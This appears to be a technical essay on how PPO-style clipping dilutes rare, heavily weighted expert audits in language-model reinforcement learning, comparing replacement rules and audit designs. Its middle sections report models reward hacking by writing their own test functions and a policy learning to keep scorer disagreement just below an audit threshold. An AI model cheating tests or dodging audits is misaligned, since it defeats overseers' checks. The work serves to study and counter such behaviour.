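Without clipping, at aK = 0.5 the bonus has doubled the output's probability and the penalty has lowered it by a third. The log probability has moved by 0.69 and 0.41 respectively. Clipping would have stopped these movements at 0.18 and 0.22, so it removes 74% of the bonus's movement and 45% of the penalty's. It also acts earlier on the bonus, which reaches a ratio of 1.2 at aK = 0.167, while the penalty reaches 0.8 at aK = 0.25. The penalty therefore stays active for 50% more passes. Raising the upper limit to 1.28 keeps the bonus active until aK = 0.219, which is still earlier than the penalty's cutoff.

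The first formula grows without limit as aK approaches 1. In practice the output's probability cannot exceed 1, but an output that started at 0.001 can still reach a ratio of 1,000. *UP* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how this growth can destabilize training. When DAPO was used without its upper edge to train a 14-billion-parameter model, the run was stable for about 80 steps, and then the length of the gradient rose to about 10¹³. The paper's own method removes both the ratio and clipping for samples with positive advantages, so each contributes A∇log π(y), but keeps both for samples with negative advantages. That run remained stable, and its best score on AIME 2024 was 51.15%, compared with 47.71% for DAPO.

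Removing the ratio and the clipping from negative advantages too made training fail within 25 steps. The formulas suggest that this happened because the ratio slows a penalty, so without it the penalty keeps its full strength however unlikely the output has become. An audited advantage of −199 would then lower the log-probability of one response about two hundred times as fast as an ordinary penalty. Bonuses differ because the ratio accelerates them, so removing it makes unclipped bonuses safer.

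With ordinary rewards, bonuses and penalties differ little in strength. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured the difference in *When Importance Sampling Misallocates Credit* while training a four-billion-parameter model with GRPO. The average ratio of a response was about 1.0004, and slightly higher for good responses than for bad ones. They argue that such gaps add up over many tokens and updates, so training reinforces good responses more than it suppresses bad ones. When they fixed all the ratios at 1, final accuracy was about the same, and entropy fell more slowly. An audited sample moves its ratio by much more than 0.0004, so the difference may not be small for audits.

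They also point out that the ratio weakens a bonus when other samples have made the output less likely. If a good token's probability has fallen from 0.9 to 0.1, its bonus has only a ninth of its original strength when the token most needs raising. This can happen to an audited bonus in the corrected design, where unaudited outputs with the same merit push the probability down.

### An audited bonus can also reverse

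In the two-part toy model of 100 similar summaries, repeated passes could turn an audited penalty into a net reward for the flaw. Swapping all the signs gives one audited summary an advantage of +199 and the other 99 an advantage of −1. The shared part h, the tendency that carries over to new summaries, should then rise. It reaches +0.10 after the first step, but the audited summary's ratio is then 1.35, so clipping removes its bonus while the penalties on the other 99 continue. The bonus becomes active again on the fourth and eighth steps, and each time it further raises the part private to that summary. After the eleventh step, no sample has a gradient and h is −0.28. New summaries with the quality the expert approved are then about 25% less likely than before the iteration.

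The penalty version ended at +0.28, so in this model neither sign is safer. Raising the upper edge to 1.28, as DAPO does, would not help. The bonus version still ends at −0.28, because h stops falling only when the 99 small penalties reach the lower edge. The penalty version gets slightly worse, ending at +0.30, because the 99 undeserved rewards can raise h a little further before they are clipped. The audited sample's own edge matters less here than the edge that clips the opposing samples.

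### Penalties on outputs that have become more likely

PPO's clipping does not limit a penalty when updates on other samples have raised the penalised output's ratio ρ above the clipping band. The penalty's gradient is then weighted by |A|ρ, which *KLip-PPO* (2026) notes grows without bound. Bonuses carry no equivalent risk, because when a rewarded output's ratio is below the band, the weight on its gradient shrinks towards zero as the ratio falls.

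An audited penalty of −199 has an effective size of 597 at a ratio of 3 and 995 at a ratio of 5. On average this is the correct weight, because the current policy produces the output 3 or 5 times as often as the policy that generated the batch. But the whole correction comes from a single sample, and a step that large can move the policy much further than intended. The most extreme advantages are mostly negative in ordinary reinforcement learning too, as Garg and colleagues found in simulated robots, so the largest weights tend to fall on negative advantages, where the ratio has no upper cap.

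Ye, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Complex Control in MOBA Games with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, met the problem while training an agent for the video game *Honor of Kings*. They generated games on thousands of processors at once, and the policies that had played them could differ considerably from the one in training. Ratios were therefore sometimes huge. Their remedy, dual-clip PPO, replaces the objective for negative advantages with

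max( min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ), cA )

where c is a constant greater than 1. They used ε = 0.2 and c = 3. The agent beat five professional players and won 2,096 of 2,100 matches against members of the public. None of this measures the value of the second clip, since their ablations tested other components. *Reinforcement Learning for High-dimensional Continuous Control in Biomechanics* (2019) had introduced a similar upper limit for negative advantages two months earlier, also because very large ratios destabilised training.

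For negative advantages, dual-clip PPO holds the objective constant once the ratio passes 3, so the gradient there is zero. An audited penalty of −199 therefore exerts a force of 577 at a ratio of 2.9 and none at 3.1. In the corrected design, unaudited summaries with the same flaw also have zero gradient there, because their advantages are positive and the gradient for positive advantages stops at a ratio of 1.2. If the ratio of every flawed summary has passed 3, those summaries provide no gradient to reduce the flaw until the next batch resets the ratios. Without the second clip, random audits would supply an average slope of −1.99 at that point.

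The situation should be rare when batches are fresh. A token can reach a ratio of 3 only if its probability started below 1/3. In the toy model with four minibatches, updates on the other summaries raised the audited summary's ratio only to 1.08 before its turn. Long delays between generating a response and training on it make the situation more likely.

Heavy penalties also remain large under the second clip. *CRAFT* (2026), which uses dual clipping to train driving policies, proves that each sample's objective stays between −c · A_max and (1 + ε) · A_max, where A_max is the largest advantage in magnitude. With A_max = 199, the limits are −597 and about 239. These limits scale with the advantage, so a penalty keeps its full audit weight up to a ratio of 3.

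### Audited penalties in training

*Audit Where Hacks Pay* reports the experiments closest to the setting described here. Besides the Countdown-Code puzzles, Li and colleagues used LeetCode programming problems, in which a model could cheat by defining its own test function, which the grader then ran. The audit ran a complete set of hidden tests for LeetCode and checked solutions against the original numbers for Countdown-Code. The models had four billion and three billion parameters. Each run started from a checkpoint where about a quarter of the outputs were cheats and continued for 40 training steps.

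In the experiments, audits covered only outputs that had passed the automatic test, so they could lower a reward but never raise one. The experiments therefore provide much evidence about audited penalties but none about audited bonuses.

In LeetCode, a passing output earned 3.5 and a well-formed failure 0.5. Li and colleagues compared two rewards for a cheat caught by an audit. The plain verdict gives it 0.5, like any other failure. The reflected penalty gives it −2.5, as far below 0.5 as the undeserved reward was above it. The choice matters because GRPO compares each response with its group. In a group of 16 with four cheats and twelve failures, each cheat has an advantage of +1.68 before any audit. If audits catch all four and apply the plain verdict, every reward in the group is 0.5 and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the audits. With the reflected penalty,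 each cheat's advantage becomes −1.68.

They also varied which outputs to audit. Their own rule audits whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passing responses, until the budget runs out. A cheat that is the only pass in its group of 16 has an advantage of 3.75, while each of twelve cheats in a group that size has 0.56, so auditing the lone cheat prevents far more reinforcement. The table gives the share of cheats during the last ten training steps in LeetCode for each random seed.

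| Passing outputs audited | Share audited | Reward for a caught cheat | Cheats in the last ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 53.4% |
| All | 100% | 0.5 | 21.1%, 1.4%, 8.4% |
| All | 100% | −2.5 | 0%, 0%, 0% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 33% | −2.5 | 0.1%, 0%, 0.2% |
| Whole groups in random order | 33% | −2.5 | 36.3%, 51.7%, 45.0% |
| Single outputs at random | 33% | −2.5 | 45.6%, 49.9%, 55.8% |
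| Groups with the fewest passes | 20% | −2.5 | 0.1%, 0.3% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 10% | −2.5 | 40.2%, 45.0% |
| Groups with the fewest passes | 10% | −11.5 | 7.9% |

Targeting the audits did not help when they applied only the plain verdict. When Li and colleagues audited the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step, 46.4% of late outputs were cheats, compared with 42.5% when they audited eight random groups. Using the reflected penalty in the targeted audits reduced the figure to 0.04%. Each result comes from one seed.

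The random audits failed because Li and colleagues did not scale the penalty of −2.5 by the audit probability in these runs. A cheat therefore earned 3.5 + 0.33 × (−2.5 − 3.5) = 1.52 on average, still three times the reward of an honest failure.

### Heavier penalties and group normalisation

Li and colleagues' runs with the penalty of −11.5 and an audit probability of 0.4 amount to inverse-probability scaling. The corrected design would give a caught cheat 3.5 + (−2.5 − 3.5)/0.4 = −11.5, so that cheats earn −2.5 on average. They tested this combination in LeetCode with two seeds. Cheating persisted in both when they drew whole groups at random for auditing. Drawing single outputs instead suppressed cheating in one seed, and the other ended at 13.7%. The share of cheats in the last ten steps was 39 percentage points lower with single outputs than with whole groups in one seed and 32 points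 lower in the other.

The average reward was the same in both versions, so the difference must come from later in the calculation. In these runs GRPO divided advantages by the group's standard deviation. If an audit catches every cheat in a group where all the passes are cheats, the larger penalty enlarges the standard deviation, and the normalised advantages are the same as with −2.5. Such a group discourages cheating with probability 0.4 and encourages it just as strongly with probability 0.6, so on average it still reinforces cheating. With single audits, the heavy penalty falls on one or a few cheats in a group, and the larger standard deviation shrinks the advantages of the cheats that escaped.

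Li and colleagues worked through an example with a group of 16 responses, of which eight were cheats, two were correct and six were failures. They added up the cheats' advantages, divided by 16 and averaged over the audits, so a lower value means cheating is discouraged more. With a penalty of −11.5, the value is +0.03 for whole-group audits and −0.15 for single audits. With a reward of 0 for caught cheats, whole-group audits give the slightly lower value, +0.12 compared with +0.13. Whole-group audits also did slightly better in training with this milder correction, by 1.2 points over the whole run, but across three seeds this difference could easily be chance.

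Making the penalty larger did not reliably compensate for a small audit budget. With 10% of passes audited, a penalty of −11.5 lowered cheating to 2% by about halfway through the run, but cheating then rose to 10% by the end and to 45% within ten steps of a continuation. An unbiased penalty at this audit rate would have been −56.5. When Li and colleagues multiplied the change in the normalised advantages by 3.1 instead, cheating fell to 0.04%, in one seed. A penalty of only −0.25 also suppressed cheating in one run that targeted the groups with the fewest passes. How much of an audit's weight remains after normalisation seems to matter more than the penalty's nominal size.

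The results were similar in Countdown-Code, where a caught cheat received −0.8. In one seed each, 0.08% of late outputs were cheats with targeted audits of 28% of the passes, compared with 50% with audits of random whole groups. With audits of single random outputs and the fully scaled penalty of −5.94, 0.8% were cheats without division by the standard deviation and 19% with it.

The scaled penalty lowered accuracy relative to the targeted rule, but its expected gradient was not the cause. A full audit has the same expected gradient on a given batch, and it came within about two points of the targeted rule on held-out problems in all three seeds. Li and colleagues also tested an unbiased correction that scales a whole group's advantages, and it lost 8.0 to 11.5 points. Giving groups with fewer passes a higher audit probability under this correction regained 6.8 points in one seed. They attribute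 the loss to the randomness of the estimate and the way it allocates audits, but have not identified which part of the randomness is responsible.

### Whether clipping was active in these runs

Li and colleagues set ε = 0.2 in both environments. In LeetCode they made one optimiser update per batch, so clipping could not have affected the results in the table or the contrast between whole groups and single outputs. In Countdown-Code they made two updates per batch, so clipping could have acted only on the second. They did not vary the clipping band or the number of updates within either environment, so no difference in their results is evidence for or against an effect of clipping.

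Their predictions are consistent with clipping playing a minor role. Using a first-order analysis that ignores clipping, they calculated the average advantage on cheats at the start of a run and predicted from its sign whether training would suppress cheating. The predictions were correct for 33 of 39 runs, including 13 of the 16 with predictions recorded in advance. However, most of these runs were in LeetCode, where clipping could not interfere.

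The weights were also moderate. In LeetCode, dividing by the standard deviation capped advantages at 3.75. In the Countdown-Code runs without this division, a single caught cheat among seven passing responses had an advantage of −6.25. An audit probability of 0.01 produces advantages about thirty times as large. A trainer who wants to learn as much as possible from each expert verdict also has a reason to take more than two steps per batch.

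## What can be changed so that audited samples keep their weight, and what does it cost?

A trainer can avoid clipping altogether, give audited samples smaller weights, exempt them from the clipping band or replace the clipping rule. Researchers have tested most of the replacement rules on ordinary rewards, but not on audits scaled by 1/q. Their effect on an audited sample therefore has to be worked out from their formulas and the two toy models.

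### One gradient step per batch

If the trainer takes one step on each batch and then samples new outputs, every ratio is 1 and every audited sample keeps its full weight. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports no clipped tokens in any run of this kind. Among its language-model runs, 8 of 45 with one update per batch failed, compared with 23 of 29 with several. The paper attributes the 8 failures to a smaller batch combined with a reward that its final recipe dropped. The runs also differed in starting model, response length, upper clipping edge and reward, so the number of updates may not explain the whole gap.

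The paper attributes the stability to small steps, each averaged over many outputs. Audits weaken this averaging because, in the plain design, a batch of 1,000 outputs with q = 0.01 has only about ten non-zero rewards, and those samples determine the step. This option also doesn't cap large advantages, so a sample with A = −199 has its full effect on the policy. Only a smaller step size can limit that effect, but it also slows learning from the other outputs.

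Taking only one step per batch also requires more data and, with audits, more of the expert's time. *APRIL* (2025), which proposes a way to speed up generation, describes using each batch only once as sample-inefficient and slow. In the toy model of 100 separate contexts, stopping after one step loses about four-fifths of the movement that repeated clipped steps would get from the audit. One step does better when unaudited rewards oppose the audit. In the toy model of 100 flawed summaries, a single step made the flaw less likely, while ten clipped passes made it more likely. One step per batch is therefore safer in the corrected design, but wasteful in the plain design with a baseline of zero.

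### More audits with smaller weights

Li and colleagues prove that if the trainer only subtracts the group mean from each reward, the expected gradient on a fresh batch depends on the audit design only through the product of each output's audit probability and its correction. One audit with a weight of 100 and ten audits with a weight of 10 therefore give the same first step on average. They differ on later steps because each audited sample has its own clipping band. The table shows the total movement in the toy model of separate contexts, with a step size of 0.001.

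| Passes | Full labels | One audit, weight 100 | Ten audits, weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 1.00 |
| 40 | 4.00 | 0.49 | 3.95 |

The ten audited answers stay inside the band for 41 passes, and clipping stops them at a total movement of about 4.1. The band still caps each sample, but the total movement it allows is roughly 0.4 times the number of audited samples, regardless of their weights. Auditing more samples therefore raises the limit, and it also reduces noise. For a flawed summary in the corrected design, the variance that audits add falls from 396 to 36 when q rises from 0.01 to 0.1.

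Auditing more samples takes more expert time. At 15 minutes each, auditing 1% of 1,000 summaries takes two and a half hours, and auditing 10% takes 25 hours.

*Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026) tested this trade-off by training a model on a reward it could exploit, with random audits that fined it according to a more trusted reward. The experiment varied the audit probability but held the expected fine constant, so rarer audits carried larger fines. For each tenfold increase in audit probability, the trained model's win rate, as assessed by a separate judge, rose by 0.039, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.065. The paper attributes part of the gain to the lower variance of the training signal. More frequent audits also bring more of the trusted reward into training, and it is unknown how much clipping contributed.

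If the number of audits is fixed, the trainer can still choose which samples to audit. Paul Christiano proposed a similar approach for tasks in which a few decisions matter far more than the rest, for example when the user would pay one cent to influence most decisions and $10,000 to influence a few. Without adjustment, such a task produces rare samples with enormous rewards. He suggested showing the model high-stakes cases more often during training and scaling their rewards down by the same factor. Each kind of case then contributes the right amount to the total, and rewards are similar in size across episodes. He thought this would help less when the important cases are extremely rare, because the model has to learn from very few examples unless lessons from other cases carry over.

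Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 patient summaries state a drug dose. The physician could audit 5% of those and 0.56% of the other 900, for the same total of ten audits. A dose summary that the judge wrongly approved would then receive −39 instead of −199 if audited, but a similar error in one of the other summaries would receive −359. Oversampling therefore moves the extreme weights to the outputs that the physician checks less often. This is a good trade-off if the judge is seldom wrong about those outputs, because an audit adds no correction and no variance when the physician agrees with the judge.

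Another way to concentrate audits is to skip outputs that the judge has already rejected. If the judge accepts half of the summaries, q doubles to 0.02 among them and the weights halve. Moya and colleagues show that the scaled audits still give an unbiased estimate of how to reduce accepted errors, provided that every accepted response has a positive chance of an audit and the auditors make no systematic mistakes. However, the audits then miss any good summaries that the judge rejected.

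A policy may learn to avoid targeted audits. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* also tried auditing outputs when two cheap scorers disagreed by more than a threshold, and found a first sign that the model was learning to keep the disagreement just below it. This evasion remained confined to outputs near the threshold. Overall, the scorers disagreed more often as the policy changed, so the experiment audited 8.2% of outputs instead of the planned 5%.

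When a simulator produces the rare cases, the trainer can generate more of them. In *Off-Environment RL with Rare Events*, Ciosek and Whiteson give the example of a helicopter that crashes only in unusual winds. Their method, OFFER, learns which winds to simulate to minimise the variance of the policy gradient, and weights each sample by the ratio of its real probability to its simulated one. A dangerous wind that the simulator produces ten times too often gets a weight of one-tenth, so the gradient remains unbiased. OFFER clearly outperformed an ordinary policy gradient on three versions of a car-driving task and on a simulated robot arm. The method requires a simulator whose conditions the trainer can set. For patient summaries, a partial substitute would be artificial records with known doses. A program could check summaries of these records without a physician, but the errors it finds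 may differ from those in summaries of real records.

### A wider band for audited samples only

PPO clips each sample separately, so a trainer could widen the clipping range for audited outputs, or remove it, and keep the usual range for the other 99%. The table shows the results of doing this with the 100 flawed summaries, one of which has A = −199. Training should lower h, the tendency to produce the flaw in new summaries.

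| Lower edge for the audited summary | h after 4 passes | h after 10 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8, as for the others | +0.02 | +0.28 |
| 0.5 | −0.21 | +0.14 |
| None | −0.21 | −0.18 |

Four passes with a full audit would have given −0.27, so the exemption restores most of the intended effect for a short series of passes. The wider band only postpones the reversal. Removing the lower edge postpones it further but does not prevent it, as in the toy model without clipping.

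Exempting audited samples from clipping is much less suitable for bonuses than for penalties. With all the signs swapped and no upper clipping limit for the audited summary, its ratio rises to 1.35, 2.07, 4.14 and 18.2 over the first four passes, because each increase makes the next step larger. The model does not limit total probability, but an output that started at 1% could move most of this distance. A trainer could therefore exempt audited penalties and keep the upper limit for audited bonuses.

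Nobody seems to have tested exempting audited samples from clipping. The closest evidence comes from Qi and colleagues, who removed the clipping band for tokens that had a probability below 0.1 when sampled. Removing both edges of the band worked best, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model learned substantially faster than with DAPO's band. Removing only the upper edge kept entropy high but did not speed up learning much. When they removed only the lower edge, learning was fast at first but deteriorated later as entropy collapsed. Their experiments used ordinary advantages, and the probability of an exempt token with an advantage of −199 would move much further per step.

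Qi and colleagues also looked for the updates that make unclipped training collapse. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve, so a stable algorithm should have approached 100% accuracy. Training collapsed without clipping, but became stable when they dropped only the updates that penalized a token whose probability had already fallen by more than 0.5. A threshold of 0.8 was too loose. The harmful updates made up at most 0.5% of the total, so exempting even 1% of outputs from clipping could destabilize training.

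Their threshold could still limit penalties that are exempt from clipping. The probability of a wrong dose could fall from 0.30 to zero without reaching the threshold, while a wrong dose that started at 0.99 would lose its gradient at 0.49. Zheng and colleagues found clipping necessary for stable training, but they had switched it off for every sample, not only for a few. In 2018, Chen, Peng and Zhang proposed adapting the clipping to the importance of the situation. *BandPO* criticises rules of this kind for adding settings with little theoretical basis that are hard to tune.

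### Rules that keep a gradient outside the band

Clipping can also limit the weight of a sample's gradient without removing the gradient. The best-known rule of this kind is CISPO, which the company MiniMax developed for a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model and described in *MiniMax-M1* (2025). In early experiments, MiniMax found that words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a turn in the model's reasoning, started out rare and quickly became more probable. Each batch was used for 16 updates, but ordinary clipping removed these words after the first, so they contributed nothing to the rest. Raising the upper limit of the clipping range, as DAPO does, helped less in this set-up.

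CISPO gives every token the gradient

min(ρ, 1 + ε_high) · A · ∇log π(y)

CISPO caps the ratio but not the advantage, however large, or the distance that a sample can move. MiniMax set no effective lower limit on the ratio, so an audited penalty with a ratio of 0.7 would still contribute −139s, where PPO contributes nothing.

In the toy model of flawed summaries, CISPO with a cap of 1.2 gives the same result as no clipping for the first 16 passes, including h = −0.18 after ten. But once h becomes positive, it keeps rising by about 0.06 per pass, because the 99 undeserved rewards never lose their gradients. Under PPO, h becomes positive sooner but stops rising at +0.28. The cap is a safeguard when the audited sample receives a bonus, because after four passes the bonus has raised its summary's ratio to 4.0, compared with 18.2 without a cap.

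On a 32-billion-parameter model, CISPO reached DAPO's score on the AIME 2024 competition in half as many training steps. MiniMax acknowledges that the cap makes the gradient slightly biased. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that the company kept using the method in later models. In Qi and colleagues' test on solvable problems, however, CISPO collapsed, and did so earlier than the same method without the cap. They suspect that the cap mostly reduces the weight of rare tokens, whose ratios vary most. One relevant difference is that MiniMax had corrected a numerical mismatch between its generating and training programs, while Qi and colleagues were studying the instability that such mismatches cause.

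*Turning Off-Policy Tokens On-Policy* (2026) offers further evidence that training can work without the clipping band if something else stabilises it. Its method, SIS, makes most tokens in a reused batch count as freshly sampled. GRPO with SIS and no clipping outperformed GRPO with ordinary clipping on mathematics and agent tasks.

Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, replace clipping with a quadratic penalty taken from *Simple Policy Optimization*. Each token's objective is

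ρA − (|A| / 2ε) · (ρ − 1)²

The penalized objective's slope in ρ is A − |A|(ρ − 1)/ε, which is zero at ρ = 1 + ε for a positive advantage and at ρ = 1 − ε for a negative one. The paper says that scaling the penalty by |A| lets larger advantages produce larger updates. Larger advantages do move ρ faster, but the size of A doesn't affect where the slope reaches zero. With ε = 0.2, a large advantage can therefore change ρ by only 20%, the same limit as in PPO.

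Beyond that point, the sample pushes the policy back. For example, if an audited penalty of −199 has lowered the sample's ratio to 0.7, the slope is +99.5. The sample that the expert rejected then makes the flaw more likely, about as strongly as the other 99 summaries do together.

Random audits also narrow the range that this rule allows. Averaged over the audit draw with the policy held fixed, the objective peaks at

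ρ = 1 + ε · E[A] / E|A|

For the flawed summary in the corrected design, E[A] is −1 and E|A| is 2.98, so the peak under the quadratic penalty is at a ratio of 0.933. This is a reduction of about 7% per batch, compared with 20% after a full audit. Under PPO, the peak stays at 0.8 with random audits. The quadratic penalty therefore seems a poor choice for corrected audits, despite good results with ordinary rewards.

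Those results came from reasoning models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and from an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a learned reward. With GRPO, training became unstable at around 8 passes per batch and collapsed by 16 in most configurations. The quadratic penalty kept training stable and reached similar accuracy, though rewards rose more slowly at first. With the learned reward, the penalty reduced the drop in general-ability benchmark scores from 12–16% to 4–5%.

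### Limits on the absolute change in probability

PPO's band treats rare and common tokens unevenly, so Qi and colleagues propose DPPO. It removes a token's gradient only if the ratio has moved in the favoured direction and the policy's distribution over next tokens has changed by more than a threshold δ. Measuring that change over a whole vocabulary takes too much memory, so their simplest version compares only the sampled token's probability before and after. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about equally well.

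*BandPO* starts from the same kind of limit, δ, and converts it into edges for the ratio. When total variation measures the change in the distribution, the edges for a token sampled with probability p are 1 − δ/p and 1 + δ/p. The token's absolute probability can therefore change by up to δ, exactly as in DPPO's simplest version. The table compares the edges for δ = 0.1 with PPO's usual band.

| Probability when sampled | Bonus stops at: PPO | Bonus stops at: limit 0.1 | Penalty stops at: PPO | Penalty stops at: limit 0.1 |
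|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.11 | 0.008 | never |
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | never | never | 0.72 | 0.8 |

An audited bonus for a rare but correct answer gains the most influence. An audited penalty on a confident error is limited more tightly than under PPO, though such errors may be the ones an expert most wants to correct. The tighter limit is meant to prevent collapse, which Qi and colleagues traced to updates on these errors.

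The limits in DPPO and BandPO do not depend on the size of the advantage, so they still cap the influence of a heavily weighted audited sample, as PPO's do. Mao and colleagues set stricter limits early in a response and add a running budget for the text so far, but these do not depend on the size of the advantage either.

The next table shows what a token sampled with probability 0.01 contributes to the gradient under each rule once its ratio is outside PPO's clipping range.

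| Rule | A = −199, ratio 0.7 | A = +199, ratio 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 | 0 |
| CISPO, cap 1.2 | −139s | +239s |
| Quadratic penalty | +70s | −279s |
| DPPO or BandPO, limit 0.1 | −139s | +279s |

DPPO learned faster than GRPO with DAPO's upper edge in five large mathematics experiments and remained stable, while each of the rival methods was unstable in some of them. It also earned higher rewards on two models trained with a learned reward model, which is closer to the cheap judge in the medical example. *BandPO* reports the average accuracy on three mathematics competitions, using a limit based on Kullback–Leibler divergence:

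| Model | Ordinary clipping | DAPO's upper edge | BandPO | BandPO, loosened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5 billion | 37.4% | 39.5% | 40.4% | 39.3% |
| Qwen, 3 billion | 17.6% | 20.5% | 22.0% | 20.5% |
| Qwen, 7 billion | 49.0% | 48.4% | 51.4% | 50.6% |
| Llama, 8 billion | 44.1% | 46.6% | 47.4% | 47.2% |

In the last column, the band for common tokens was as wide as DAPO's, and accuracy fell on all four models. This is a reason not to widen the band for every token to protect a few audits. The extra computation is modest. The limit based on total variation has a simple formula, while the limit based on Kullback–Leibler divergence requires a numerical search or a precomputed table.

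### When limiting outliers is worth the bias

The opposite view is that a trainer should not try to preserve the full weight. A correct average does not help much if a single sample can ruin the policy, and capping extreme penalties often helped the simulated robots of Garg and colleagues. *ABC-Align* makes the strongest case for accepting bias when human labels are scarce. Frankel and colleagues multiply the correction from human labels by a factor a between 0 and 1. At a = 1 the gradient is unbiased. Smaller values leave some of the cheap labels' bias in place and reduce the noise. If there are many more cheap labels than human ones, the factor with the smallest expected squared error is

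a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the size of the bias in the cheap gradient, n the number of human labels, and S the part of the human-label variance that the cheap labels cannot predict. The method estimates the best factor during training.

Frankel and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, using human labels for 1% of the examples and cheap labels that were wrong 20% of the time. Their biased method reached an accuracy of 0.77, compared with 0.70 for an unbiased combination of both kinds of label and 0.64 for human labels alone. They also tried cheap labels from another reward model, which agreed with people on 74% of pairs and had systematic biases. With human labels for 5% of the examples, the accuracies were 0.78, 0.71 and 0.66, in the same order. The advantage was smaller when they trained a policy with GRPO on school mathematics. The biased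 method reached 72.1% with trusted rewards on 5% of the prompts, about 1.5 to 2 points above the unbiased one.

The same trade-off can be calculated for audits. Suppose the trainer multiplies every correction in the corrected design by a. For m flawed summaries in a batch, the average reward then has a squared bias of 4(1 − a)² and a variance of 396a²/m, and the sum is smallest at

a = m / (m + 99)

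With 100 flawed summaries, a is about 0.5, so the caught summary receives −99 instead of −199, and the average reward for the flaw is close to 0 instead of −1. The estimate with the smallest error in one batch would therefore hardly discourage the flaw. Averaging over ten such batches reduces the noise but not the bias. Treating the ten batches as one, with m = 1,000, gives a = 0.91 and an average reward of about −0.82.

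The acceptable amount of bias therefore depends on the purpose of the audits. If the judge makes scattered errors, shrinking the corrections does little harm. If the audits exist to catch a flaw that the judge consistently rewards, the correction must stay large enough to make the flaw's average reward negative, which here requires a to be above 0.5. Frankel and colleagues' reward-model experiments used fixed sets of responses, so no policy could shift its outputs towards the judge's mistakes.

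A chosen factor also limits outliers more predictably than clipping does, because it applies equally on every step and the trainer knows its value in advance.

### What to log

A trainer who keeps ordinary clipping can measure how much it affects the audits, but the overall share of clipped tokens is not enough to show this. *BandPO* clipped about as many tokens as ordinary clipping did, yet almost none of them were rare tokens clipped at the upper edge. With ordinary clipping, such tokens made up about 20% of all clipped tokens, and as much as 60% early in training.

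For audited samples, the useful records are:

- the share of their tokens that clipping removes, separately for penalties and bonuses and next to the same share for unaudited samples
- the gradient step at which each audited sample first loses tokens
- the distribution of their ratios before every step, including the lowest and highest values

Checking the ratios before the first step can also reveal a mismatch between the generating and training programs. Qi and colleagues found that the limit must apply to changes measured from the generating program's probabilities. When they measured changes from recomputed probabilities instead, training collapsed.

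*Stabilizing Off-Policy Training for Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Turn-Level Importance Sampling* (2025) measures the length of the gradient that clipping removes. This takes the advantages into account, whereas a count of clipped tokens treats an advantage of 1 and one of −199 alike. The method takes smaller steps on batches where this length is large. Smaller steps would not restore the gradient of a clipped audited sample, but they would slow the updates from unaudited samples that push the policy the other way.

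A simpler measure is the share of its weight that a sample keeps over all passes. The trainer records the sample's ratio on each pass, or zero if clipping has removed its gradient, and averages these values. In the toy model of flawed summaries, the audited summary has a gradient only on the first, third and seventh of ten passes, with ratios of 1.00, 0.81 and 0.88, so it keeps 27% of its weight. The 99 unaudited summaries keep 82%. If the two shares start to diverge after the first pass, the trainer can stop there and sample a new batch.
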